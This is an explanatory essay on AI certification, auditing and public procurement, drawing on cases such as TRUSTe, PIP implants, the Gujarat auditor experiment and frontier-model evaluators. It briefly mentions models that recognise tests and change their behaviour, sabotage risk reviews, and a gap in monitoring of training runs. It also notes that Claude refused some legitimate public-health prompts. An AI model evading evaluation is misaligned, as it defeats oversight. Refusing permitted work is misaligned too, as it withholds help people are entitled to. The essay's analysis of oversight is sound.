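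Insisting on a label can exclude good tools even when the certifier is strict. In the example, 372 of the 600 good tools have no label, so a city that bought only labelled tools would rule out most of the good ones.

### TRUSTe and the privacy seals

The United States relied on seals of this kind for online privacy, and in 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed them as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. The best-known seal belonged to TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used the condition above to test whether the seal was informative.

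Edelman judged which websites were trustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a new email address in each site's forms, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those certified by TRUSTe were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so an untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely to carry it.

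Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, in case the sites with seals had done worse only because they were more complicated and so had more ways to fail an automatic test. The certified sites still did worse.

TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and decided that none required a member to change anything. Standards may also have slipped as the programme grew. None of the 28 members in January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 did. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because Edelman had no test results from the 1990s and had to assume that sites had not changed since.

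BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor to TRUSTe, evaluated its applicants in detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy, compared with 5.4% of TRUSTe's. These numbers are too small to establish that BBBOnLine's members were better than ordinary websites. The stricter seal also failed to spread. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new ones.

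TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected an earlier version of the study. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal, that every successful applicant had to change something first, and that one of the four bad sites Edelman named had never held a certificate and was on the member list by mistake. The 12% failure rate is weak evidence that buyers can trust the seal, because the lax certifier in the invented example turns away 18% of applicants and buyers would still do better to avoid its label.

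TRUSTe's better argument was that SiteAdvisor measured something else. TRUSTe's seal covered privacy policies, and its rules did not restrict spyware or the number of emails, so a site could send someone hundreds of messages a week without breaking them. Although this is a reasonable defence of TRUSTe's reviewers, it does little to defend the seal, because an ordinary visitor would take the seal to mean that the site was safe. Buyers can misread an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the same way.

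In November 2014, the FTC announced a complaint against TRUSTe itself, alleging that on more than 1,000 occasions between 2006 and January 2013 the company had not carried out the annual recertifications that its website advertised. After becoming a for-profit company in 2008, TRUSTe also did not make its clients stop describing it as a non-profit. It agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting how it certified companies, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March.

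The case shows that a certifier can skip its checks for years before a regulator intervenes. It was also about false claims, so a certifier that openly applied very weak criteria and rechecked every client on time would have given the FTC much less basis for a complaint, even if its seal was just as uninformative.

TRUSTe changed its name to TrustArc in 2017 and now offers a certificate for responsible AI. MarTech Series lists it among the credentials of the advertising measurement company IAS, along with ISO/IEC 42001 and an "Ethical AI" certificate from the Alliance for Audited Media. TRUSTe's history doesn't show that the new certificate is lax. But three certificates don't necessarily give a buyer three times as much evidence as one, since all three certifiers may have looked at the same policies.

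### Whether labels change what people trust

If buyers ignored uninformative seals, companies would stop paying for them. Edelman suggests that such seals survive because some people learn slowly, so later, less trustworthy members benefit from the reputation of the early, trustworthy ones. Bailey (2014) reported in *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* that the FTC called seals "persuasive to consumers". Edelman also cites an earlier study of comparison-shopping sites in which merchants with seals could charge higher prices without losing customers.

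Early experiments with AI labels had mixed results. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302 about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A label increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it in both, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but was less effective at easing worries about the model's performance. That reaction is sensible if the label certifies good management, but the interviewees may have associated seals with data protection because they had seen them used for that before.

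*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but did increase it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The two studies can both be right if a label raises trust mainly through its issuer's reputation. In that case, a label from a respected body could raise trust regardless of the quality of the audit behind it.

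Neither result shows that labels help people choose. Trust helps buyers only if they place it in the better product, and TRUSTe's seal would count as a success in a study that measured only whether a seal raises trust. A better experiment would ask people to choose among good and bad tools with labels of different strictness, and measure how often they picked a good one. If people trusted the 73% label and the 54% label equally, the lax certifier, whose audits are presumably cheaper, would win most of the customers.

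### The case for certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think that certification could do much more than it does now. They start from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones refuse to pay extra for any. An AI company that spends heavily on safety looks much like one that only advertises it, so the spending brings in no extra money. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, while only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and investors may tend to give the respectable answer to the first question. Their low rating of their own ability is more believable because it is unflattering.

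In their view, publishing more information would not solve this. Regulators, competitors and people who want to sue can use a company's published account of its system's weaknesses against it, a risk the company avoids by keeping quiet. Certification might avoid this problem, because an auditor can see the weaknesses without the company having to publish them. The buyer then has to trust the auditor's judgement instead of reading the evidence.

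They compared existing instruments and found many checks on procedures but hardly any on results. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 as strong on assurance and on covering a system's whole life, but gave it no credit for evidence of impact or for signalling to the market. The last rating is hard to reconcile with the fact that companies announce their certificates to the press, since they clearly think customers will notice. A fairer criticism would be that customers notice the certificate but learn little from it.

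One proposal is independent certification in tiers. A company could reach the lowest tier with evidence that responsible organisations mostly have already, while higher tiers would require stronger evidence of good results in real use. For the CV tool, a high tier might require figures from cities that had used it for a year, showing that they hired better people and that applicants from poorer districts had not lost out. Such a requirement would catch the lateness problem.

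The tiers are modelled on LEED, an American rating system for green buildings, in which a building earns points in several areas and needn't do well in all of them. This makes the scheme easier to join, but it works better when a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. A building with poor water use and excellent insulation may still be good for the environment overall. But excellent security doesn't help an applicant whom the CV tool rejects because of her commute, so a scheme for hiring tools would need a minimum fairness score that no other score could offset.

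Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that companies lack the means to measure what the certificate would require. They reply that frontier developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so the task is to standardise this evidence and have outsiders verify it. This conflicts with the first half of their paper, where they argue that current tests examine models instead of deployed systems, that capable models can increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour, and that no mature way of measuring benefit exists. Outside verification would make the evidence more trustworthy, but it would not fix these problems with measurement. They expect the requirements for each tier to rise as measurement improves. Until then, most certificates would be in the lowest tier, which would give buyers little more information than existing schemes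 do.

The second objection is that this is a job for law. They reply that regulation sets the minimum but often arrives too late, and that certification can give buyers a signal in the meantime. They say explicitly that certification does not replace regulation, so their paper supports the claims that self-regulation can fill a gap or complement the law, but not the claim that it can replace the law. The speed argument is weaker for their proposal than for certification in general, because their proposal relies on evidence from a year of real use, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

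A Connecticut law of June 2026 creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify whether AI systems meet safety and governance objectives defined by the state. This is much closer to co-regulation than to a label that companies invent for themselves. It also avoids one of TRUSTe's main weaknesses, which was that TRUSTe both sold its seal and decided what the seal meant.

The last objection is that buyers may not care enough to change what they buy. The paper accepts that many decisions depend on price, convenience, speed or brand, and concludes that certification has to become part of purchasing rules, investors' checks and insurance prices. Its example is SOC 2, which no law required but which became practically compulsory once large customers demanded it from their suppliers. This is good evidence that buyers can make a certificate common, but the paper gives no figures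 on whether the certified companies became more secure.

The label arithmetic gives some support to their conclusion. When large buyers insist on a certificate, makers of good products who would not otherwise have applied must do so. In the invented example, this would raise the reliability of the strict certifier's label from 73% towards 83%. But every vendor would also need the certificate to stay in business, and many would look for the certifier most likely to grant it. If competition for those vendors raised the pass rate for bad applicants from 30% to 70%, the label would be only 67% reliable even with every maker applying. That is below the 73% the strict certifier achieved when few good makers applied.

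## How audits check the promises, and who checks the auditors

Competition for clients could make auditors as lenient as certifiers, including the auditors that six frontier developers have promised to hire under the White House Accord. Even an auditor who isn't trying to please the client can write a misleading report by carefully examining the wrong things.

### What an audit needs

Suppose the city hires an auditor to examine the CV-ranking tool. The auditor needs criteria more specific than "fair". A usable criterion would be that good applicants from every district reach the shortlist at similar rates, with "good" defined without using the vendor's data on lateness. The city and the auditor then have to agree on the scope, such as whether the audit covers only the ranking model or also what recruiters do with the rankings.

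Access determines how much the auditor can find out. Documents show what the vendor meant to do. Engineers can explain why they chose lateness, especially if no manager is present. But the auditor has to run the tool to learn how it ranks ten thousand real CVs. Frontier developers have often restricted this last kind of access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers got days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and that researchers often shared one connection with a cap on its use. If a tester finds nothing dangerous under those conditions, that is rather weak evidence that the model is safe.

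The evidence should also predate the audit. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records that staff make as they work. A test log from the day of the test is better evidence than a memo written after the auditor announced a visit.

The auditor then gives an opinion, and should say how sure they are of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research institute AVERI, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any deception that matters. Current audits reach level 1 at best, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now every frontier audit depends considerably on the company's honesty.

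Finally, someone entitled to act on the audit report must read it. The city can withhold payment. The rejected applicant can't act on a report she never sees, and the board committee that receives the accord's audits can act but may prefer not to.

### Three jobs with one name

People use the word "audit" for at least three different jobs:

| Job | Question | Main evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
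| Governance audit | Does the company follow sound procedures? | Policies, records, interviews | A bad product with tidy records |
| Technical evaluation | What does the model do under test? | Test results | Whatever the tests leave out, including how staff use the model |
| Check of claims | Does the evidence support what the company says? | The company's argument and the data behind it | Risks about which the company made no claim |

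An audit under ISO/IEC 42001 checks governance, whereas METR (2026) checked specific claims when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and recommended investigating further whether the model recognises when it is being tested. This is more useful than a pass mark because readers can see where the argument might fail.

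Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that frontier auditors focus on trying to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and report the results publicly. This only works if the claims are specific enough to be proved false, and a claim to have "robust internal controls" is too vague. The results of technical evaluations are also hard for outsiders to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, admits that there are no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, so assessors design their studies differently.

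### Clean reports on risky systems

OpenAI's incomplete monitoring of its training runs could easily have earned a clean report. Suppose an auditor had arrived a month before the Hugging Face break-in to check whether the monitoring system worked, and 150 of the 200 runs in which models used tools had monitors. The auditor stages a break-in attempt in 30 of the monitored runs, and every alarm goes off. The report is clean and accurate, but it doesn't mention the 50 runs without monitors, because the contract covered the monitoring system and not the training.

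Testing the finished model would not have helped either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the break-in happened at a much earlier stage of development than outsiders usually test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a developer with an employee's access, but the timing still supports it. Brundage and colleagues call the general mistake of judging a whole organisation after examining one part of it an "abstraction error". They want auditors to cover information security, internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions, and they want findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds.

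Even good reviews often have a narrow scope. In another review, METR (2026) examined only the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR stated this limit plainly, but people can still assume that such a review covers more than it does, as they can with a narrow certificate.

The best-known example of a certifier failing to check the product itself involves breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). EU law required an approved certifier to assess PIP's quality system, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland did so. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. According to *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, the certifier made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 but never looked at PIP's business records or had the implants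 inspected. PIP's founder later admitted telling employees to hide the truth from the inspectors. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

Paperwork can still be useful to auditors if they check records that were not prepared for them. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone, but the certifier had relied on papers that PIP prepared for it. In an AI audit, the equivalent might be computing bills, which would reveal a large training run missing from the developer's list. The court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, although they had to act once evidence suggested that a device might break the rules. PIP's certifier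 could therefore miss the fraud for a decade while doing roughly what the rules required in an ordinary year.

### When the audited company pays

TÜV Rheinland presented itself as a victim of PIP's deception. Other auditors have reasons not to look too closely. An auditor that earns $200,000 a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five years has $1 million at stake in staying on good terms. That incentive exists even without a bribe, as long as the developer is free to choose another auditor next year.

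The best evidence on this problem comes from Indian factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant itself hired and paid.

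The regulator required audit teams to have relevant degrees and to renew their certificates every two years. It limited each team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, and plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (about $200 to $300).

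The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, at the same places and typically within ten days or so.
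4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year only, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the quarter in between earned 40,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under the old system, where 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because a very clean result would have attracted attention. The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and the reform closed 50% to 70% of that gap.

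About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues also measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at those in the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, as one would expect, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). The improvement held when the researchers compared the same firm's reports under the two systems, so it did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

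The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. There is some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the auditor's work, and auditors known for leniency would still win clients if back-checks were the only change.

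Gujarat's old audit system was largely corrupt even though it already had certified auditors, rotation and penalties for lying, which are much the same safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. Plants presumably cleaned up because they expected accurate reports to reach the regulator, which could close a plant or cut off its electricity. A voluntary scheme could copy all four changes and get honest reports without any change in conduct, because nobody would have to act on the reports.

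Back-checks are also harder for AI than for chimney emissions, which two laboratories can measure with the same equipment. Two evaluators may disagree about how to test a model for deception, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. This is a reason to begin with checks that a second team can easily repeat, such as counting how many training runs have monitors.

### New York's audit law

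New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools like the one in the CV example. An employer that uses such a tool must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year, post a summary of the audit online and notify applicants. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If the tool shortlists 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. American discrimination cases often use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool without violating this law.

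For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no such tool. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Perhaps the tools were fair, or perhaps employers with worse figures concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

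The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising, since few applicants know that a tool rejected them. Three quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools were misrouted. The department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

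The law made audits compulsory, as they were in Gujarat, and required independent auditors, but this achieved little while employers could decide whether the law applied to them and the regulator mostly waited for complaints. How voluntary AI audits compare with state regulation therefore depends on how well the regulation is supervised, since a law that nobody supervises may work no better than a voluntary code.

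### Who counts as independent

The White House Accord does not define what makes its external auditors independent. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells such audits, objects that the accord does not say who is qualified or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Stricter rules would probably bring Schellman business, but the objection is correct, because the accord's text would not stop a developer from having the firm that designed its controls also audit them.

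On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and concedes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool.

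On the same day, a group of twelve evaluation organisations published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a condition Accenture seems not to meet. The letter also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report, prompt access to the board, and the freedom to publish with only limited, temporary redactions. Anthropic acknowledged the funding problem, but it did not have to wait for a government to solve it. A few developers could set up a funding pool themselves, for which a billion dollars would be a generous initial sum.

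Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks better. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz approved of the choice of assessors but found that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

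In all these cases, the developer chose its examiner, and it can also turn one down. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published on the legal site Just Security, Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The right to publish improves on earlier practice because a developer can no longer suppress a bad result. But an evaluator who finds a serious danger can only tell people about it, and the company still decides whether to release the model.

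Ties other than payment from the developer could also bias auditors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry through shared donors and staff who move between the two. For example, a co-founder of AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, sits on METR's board. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported similar attacks on evaluators with close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much work on AI risk.

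These ties could bias findings in either direction. A donor who fears catastrophe may like alarming findings, while one who owns shares in a developer may not. Very strict rules would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, because they learned it at a developer. There is therefore a good case for disclosure and waiting periods, and a weaker one for disqualifying everyone who has worked in the industry.

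According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the employment check in the forum's own standard, AEF-1, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could be considering a job offer from the developer, at four times the salary, while writing the report. Better drafting could close that gap, but no disclosure form removes an evaluator's incentive to be lenient in order to be invited back. Random assignment would remove that incentive, but it needs a large pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously.

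AVERI's paper has the most developed plan for supervising the auditors. Set beside the Gujarat experiment, it is strong on oversight and vaguer about money:

| Problem | Gujarat experiment | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies shop for a lenient auditor | Random assignment | Standard terms of engagement, waiting periods between industry and audit jobs |
| The client pays | A common pool at a fixed rate | Disclosure now, other payment models to be explored "urgently" |
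| Nobody checks the auditor's work | Unannounced repeat measurements | An "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation |

AVERI's proposed "auditor of auditors" is modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of listed American companies since 2002. That body decides who may audit, investigates bad work and sets fines, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. AVERI's plan would therefore probably catch careless auditors more reliably than those who go easy on their clients, unless the new body also repeated some of the auditors' tests.

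The plan also depends on the state, because the government would have to approve the new body's standards. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create independent verification outside the developers, and its supporters, writing in Fortune (2026), expect it to create a market that attracts engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Even Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments should require frontier developers to use external evaluators and answer to the government. If such a duty becomes law, New York's experience suggests that the regulator should have enough staff to look for missing audits, and that developers should not decide whether the duty applies to them.

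## How buyers turn standards into contract terms

Buyers are well placed to make a voluntary standard binding because they can refuse to pay, whereas an evaluator who finds a danger can only report it. Buyers' influence depends on whether they check that the company has done what they asked, and on how badly they need the product.

### One purchase from start to finish

The city that wants to buy the CV-ranking tool starts by describing its need. Suppose 9,000 people applied for 300 jobs last year, and its four recruiters could not read every CV properly. If the city writes "we need an AI ranking tool", it rules out hiring two more recruiters or asking applicants a few short questions. Codes and certificates can't correct a mistake at this stage, because they are all written for a product that somebody already wants.

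Officials next do market research, asking vendors what they can offer. Codes and certificates first appear at this stage, mostly in brochures. Officials should find out how many vendors hold a certificate before they demand it, because if only one of six does, that vendor is certain to win.

The tender criteria determine how compulsory the standard is. The city can require a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a vendor manages its AI, so that a vendor without it or an equivalent can't win. Or it can award points for the certificate. Suppose price counts for 60 points out of 100, the cheapest bidder gets all 60, and the others get proportionally fewer. If the certificate earns 5 points, a certified vendor can charge about 9% more than the cheapest, uncertified one and still tie with it. On a €200,000 contract, that makes the certificate worth about €18,000. If certification costs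 €40,000, a vendor would do better to cut its price, unless other cities ask for the same certificate.

The bidders then send their evidence. The city should read the scope of each certificate and ask for the audit report behind it, which may show what the auditor sampled. A signature on a code of conduct is less useful, because it commits the vendor to its trade association and gives the city no rights. The city can gain rights by copying the promise into the contract, along with the date of the version of the code it relies on. If the contract only mentions "the association's code", the association might later weaken the code, which would also weaken the city's contract.

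Before paying in full, the city runs an acceptance test, because none of the earlier steps shows how the tool treats this city's applicants. It could try the tool on last year's applicants and compare how often people from each district reach the shortlist. After that, the city monitors the tool by repeating the test whenever the vendor changes the model. If the results get worse, the city can set a deadline for repairs, withhold payment or end the contract. Ending the contract protects future applicants but doesn't help those the tool has already wrongly rejected.

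### An audit clause from the EU

Few cities have lawyers who can write all this from scratch. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give them a schedule to attach to an ordinary contract. Hiring tools count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, so the city would use this version. The Commission also offers a lighter version for other AI and a commentary, according to its *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. The Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* notes that the AI Act does not require either version, so buyers can ignore both. The clauses bind a vendor only once it signs a contract that includes them.

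Under the audit clause, Article 20, the city may audit the vendor once a year, and again after any substantial change to the system. The vendor must provide the information that the city requires, make staff available for interviews and let the auditors into its premises. The city then writes a report and sets a reasonable deadline for fixing any defects. A vendor that misses the deadline is "in default by operation of law", and the city can then use whatever remedies the main contract and national law provide for a default. The city may also publish the audit's conclusions.

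Article 20 avoids the main problem that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. Under Article 20, the city chooses and pays the auditor. It also pays the vendor a reasonable fee for cooperating, unless the audit shows that the vendor failed to do its job. But a city paying €60,000 a year for a tool may not want to spend another €30,000 on auditing it, so it may not use its right to audit.

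Other clauses would help with the lateness problem. The vendor has to examine what its data are supposed to measure, look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and document what the system is designed to optimise. It would therefore have to tell the city in writing that it had treated punctuality as the sign of a good employee, and an official who read this might well object.

The clauses still leave the hardest judgements open. The vendor decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and carries out the conformity assessment itself. The annex on accuracy is blank except for an instruction to describe the required levels. If the city leaves it blank, or writes "appropriate accuracy", its auditor will have little to measure against. "Delivery" happens when the vendor tells the city that the system meets the agreed conditions, so a city that wants to test the tool before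 accepting it should say so in the main contract. The clause that would help the city explain a decision to a rejected applicant is optional.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells called the 2025 update minor and complained that the commentary explains little about how to apply the clauses. The criticism is fair, because the buyers who most need model clauses are the least able to supply the missing details themselves.

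### What Washington asks of its suppliers

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, sets rules for how American federal agencies use and buy AI. In April 2025, it replaced its Biden-era memoranda with two less strict ones. For "high-impact" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a benefit, M-25-21 requires agencies to test the system beforehand, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. M-25-22, on buying AI, tells agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

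The second memorandum does not cover AI in some common commercial products. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* quotes part of the test for this exclusion, which is whether the product was customised for government and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. The purchasing rules might therefore not apply to a feature that ranks job applicants within standard personnel software, although it could harm applicants as much as a separate tool.

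A third memorandum, M-26-04, of December 2025, uses contracts for a different purpose. The government's plan of that July, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called for contracts only with developers of large language models that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". President Trump's Executive Order 14319, from the same month, required such models to follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. M-26-04 told agencies how to apply these principles and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Vendors have to supply documents such as their acceptable use policy and a summary of the model. An agency can easily check whether it has received these, but "neutrality" is at least as hard to test as "robust" is in the White House Accord. An official who disliked a model's answers on a political subject would have wide discretion to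 call them biased.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies can buy from, has gone furthest towards a standard clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contracting officers to put the clause into every contract for AI capabilities. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) reported that the clause would also have overridden the seller's commercial terms. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the seller's safety policy.

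Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-employee company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to vouch for the developer of the model inside its tool, although it accepted that developer's terms by clicking a button and could not negotiate them. Lawyers call such a requirement a flow-down clause because the main supplier has to pass it on to its own suppliers. These clauses can spread a good standard to companies that never deal with the government, but they can also leave a small firm legally responsible for something it has no power to change.

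Sellers objected to the draft's breadth. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) proposed applying the clause only to AI that produces the work the government is paying for, and not to incidental AI, such as a feature in an office program. It also thought the ban on AI components from non-American entities was too broad.

GSA published a narrower proposal on 17 June 2026, covering only large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that it pulls back from the sweeping licence. The proposal protects trade secrets and requires the government to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending the contract for cause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) predicts that contractors will still face substantial obligations if GSA finalises the clause. The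 clause is not binding until then, but vendors planning next year's bids have good reason to prepare for it.

### California's disclosures and Dubai's seal

Under a 2023 executive order, California wrote purchasing guidelines for generative AI that call for bidders to disclose when their product contains it and for officials to assess the risk before signing. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against harms such as illegal content and unlawful discrimination. These certifications are weak evidence about a product because the vendor makes them itself. But a company that signs a false one to win a public contract risks losing the contract and being sued, which is more than it risks by breaking a trade association's code.

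Dubai has tied a label to public contracts. It launched the Dubai AI Seal in January 2025 for companies licensed in the emirate, and announced that government bodies would work only with AI companies that hold it. The seal is free, which removes the cost that keeps small firms out of many schemes. Companies receive one of six grades, from S down to E, which reflect factors such as their activities, number of specialised staff and contribution to the economy.

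The city would learn very little about a CV-ranking tool from these criteria. A vendor with eighty engineers and several big partnerships could get a high grade for a tool that penalises long commutes, while a careful firm of five people got a low one. The seal may well keep out companies that do no real AI work. But it shows that a government can require its suppliers to hold a label that does not measure safety at all.

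### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Buyers can also use their power to remove a supplier's safeguards. The clearest case is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War.

Most of the facts are undisputed and appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already loosened its usual rules for this customer, permitting offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it kept two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could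 not see how the Pentagon used the model.

Some loosening of this kind is sensible. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Public health officials have good reasons to ask questions about diseases that a developer might not want its model to answer for everyone.

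In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", and in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a term into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but refused to give up those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. "Lawful" was therefore not enough for the company, because a contract that permits everything lawful also permits uses the law failed to anticipate.

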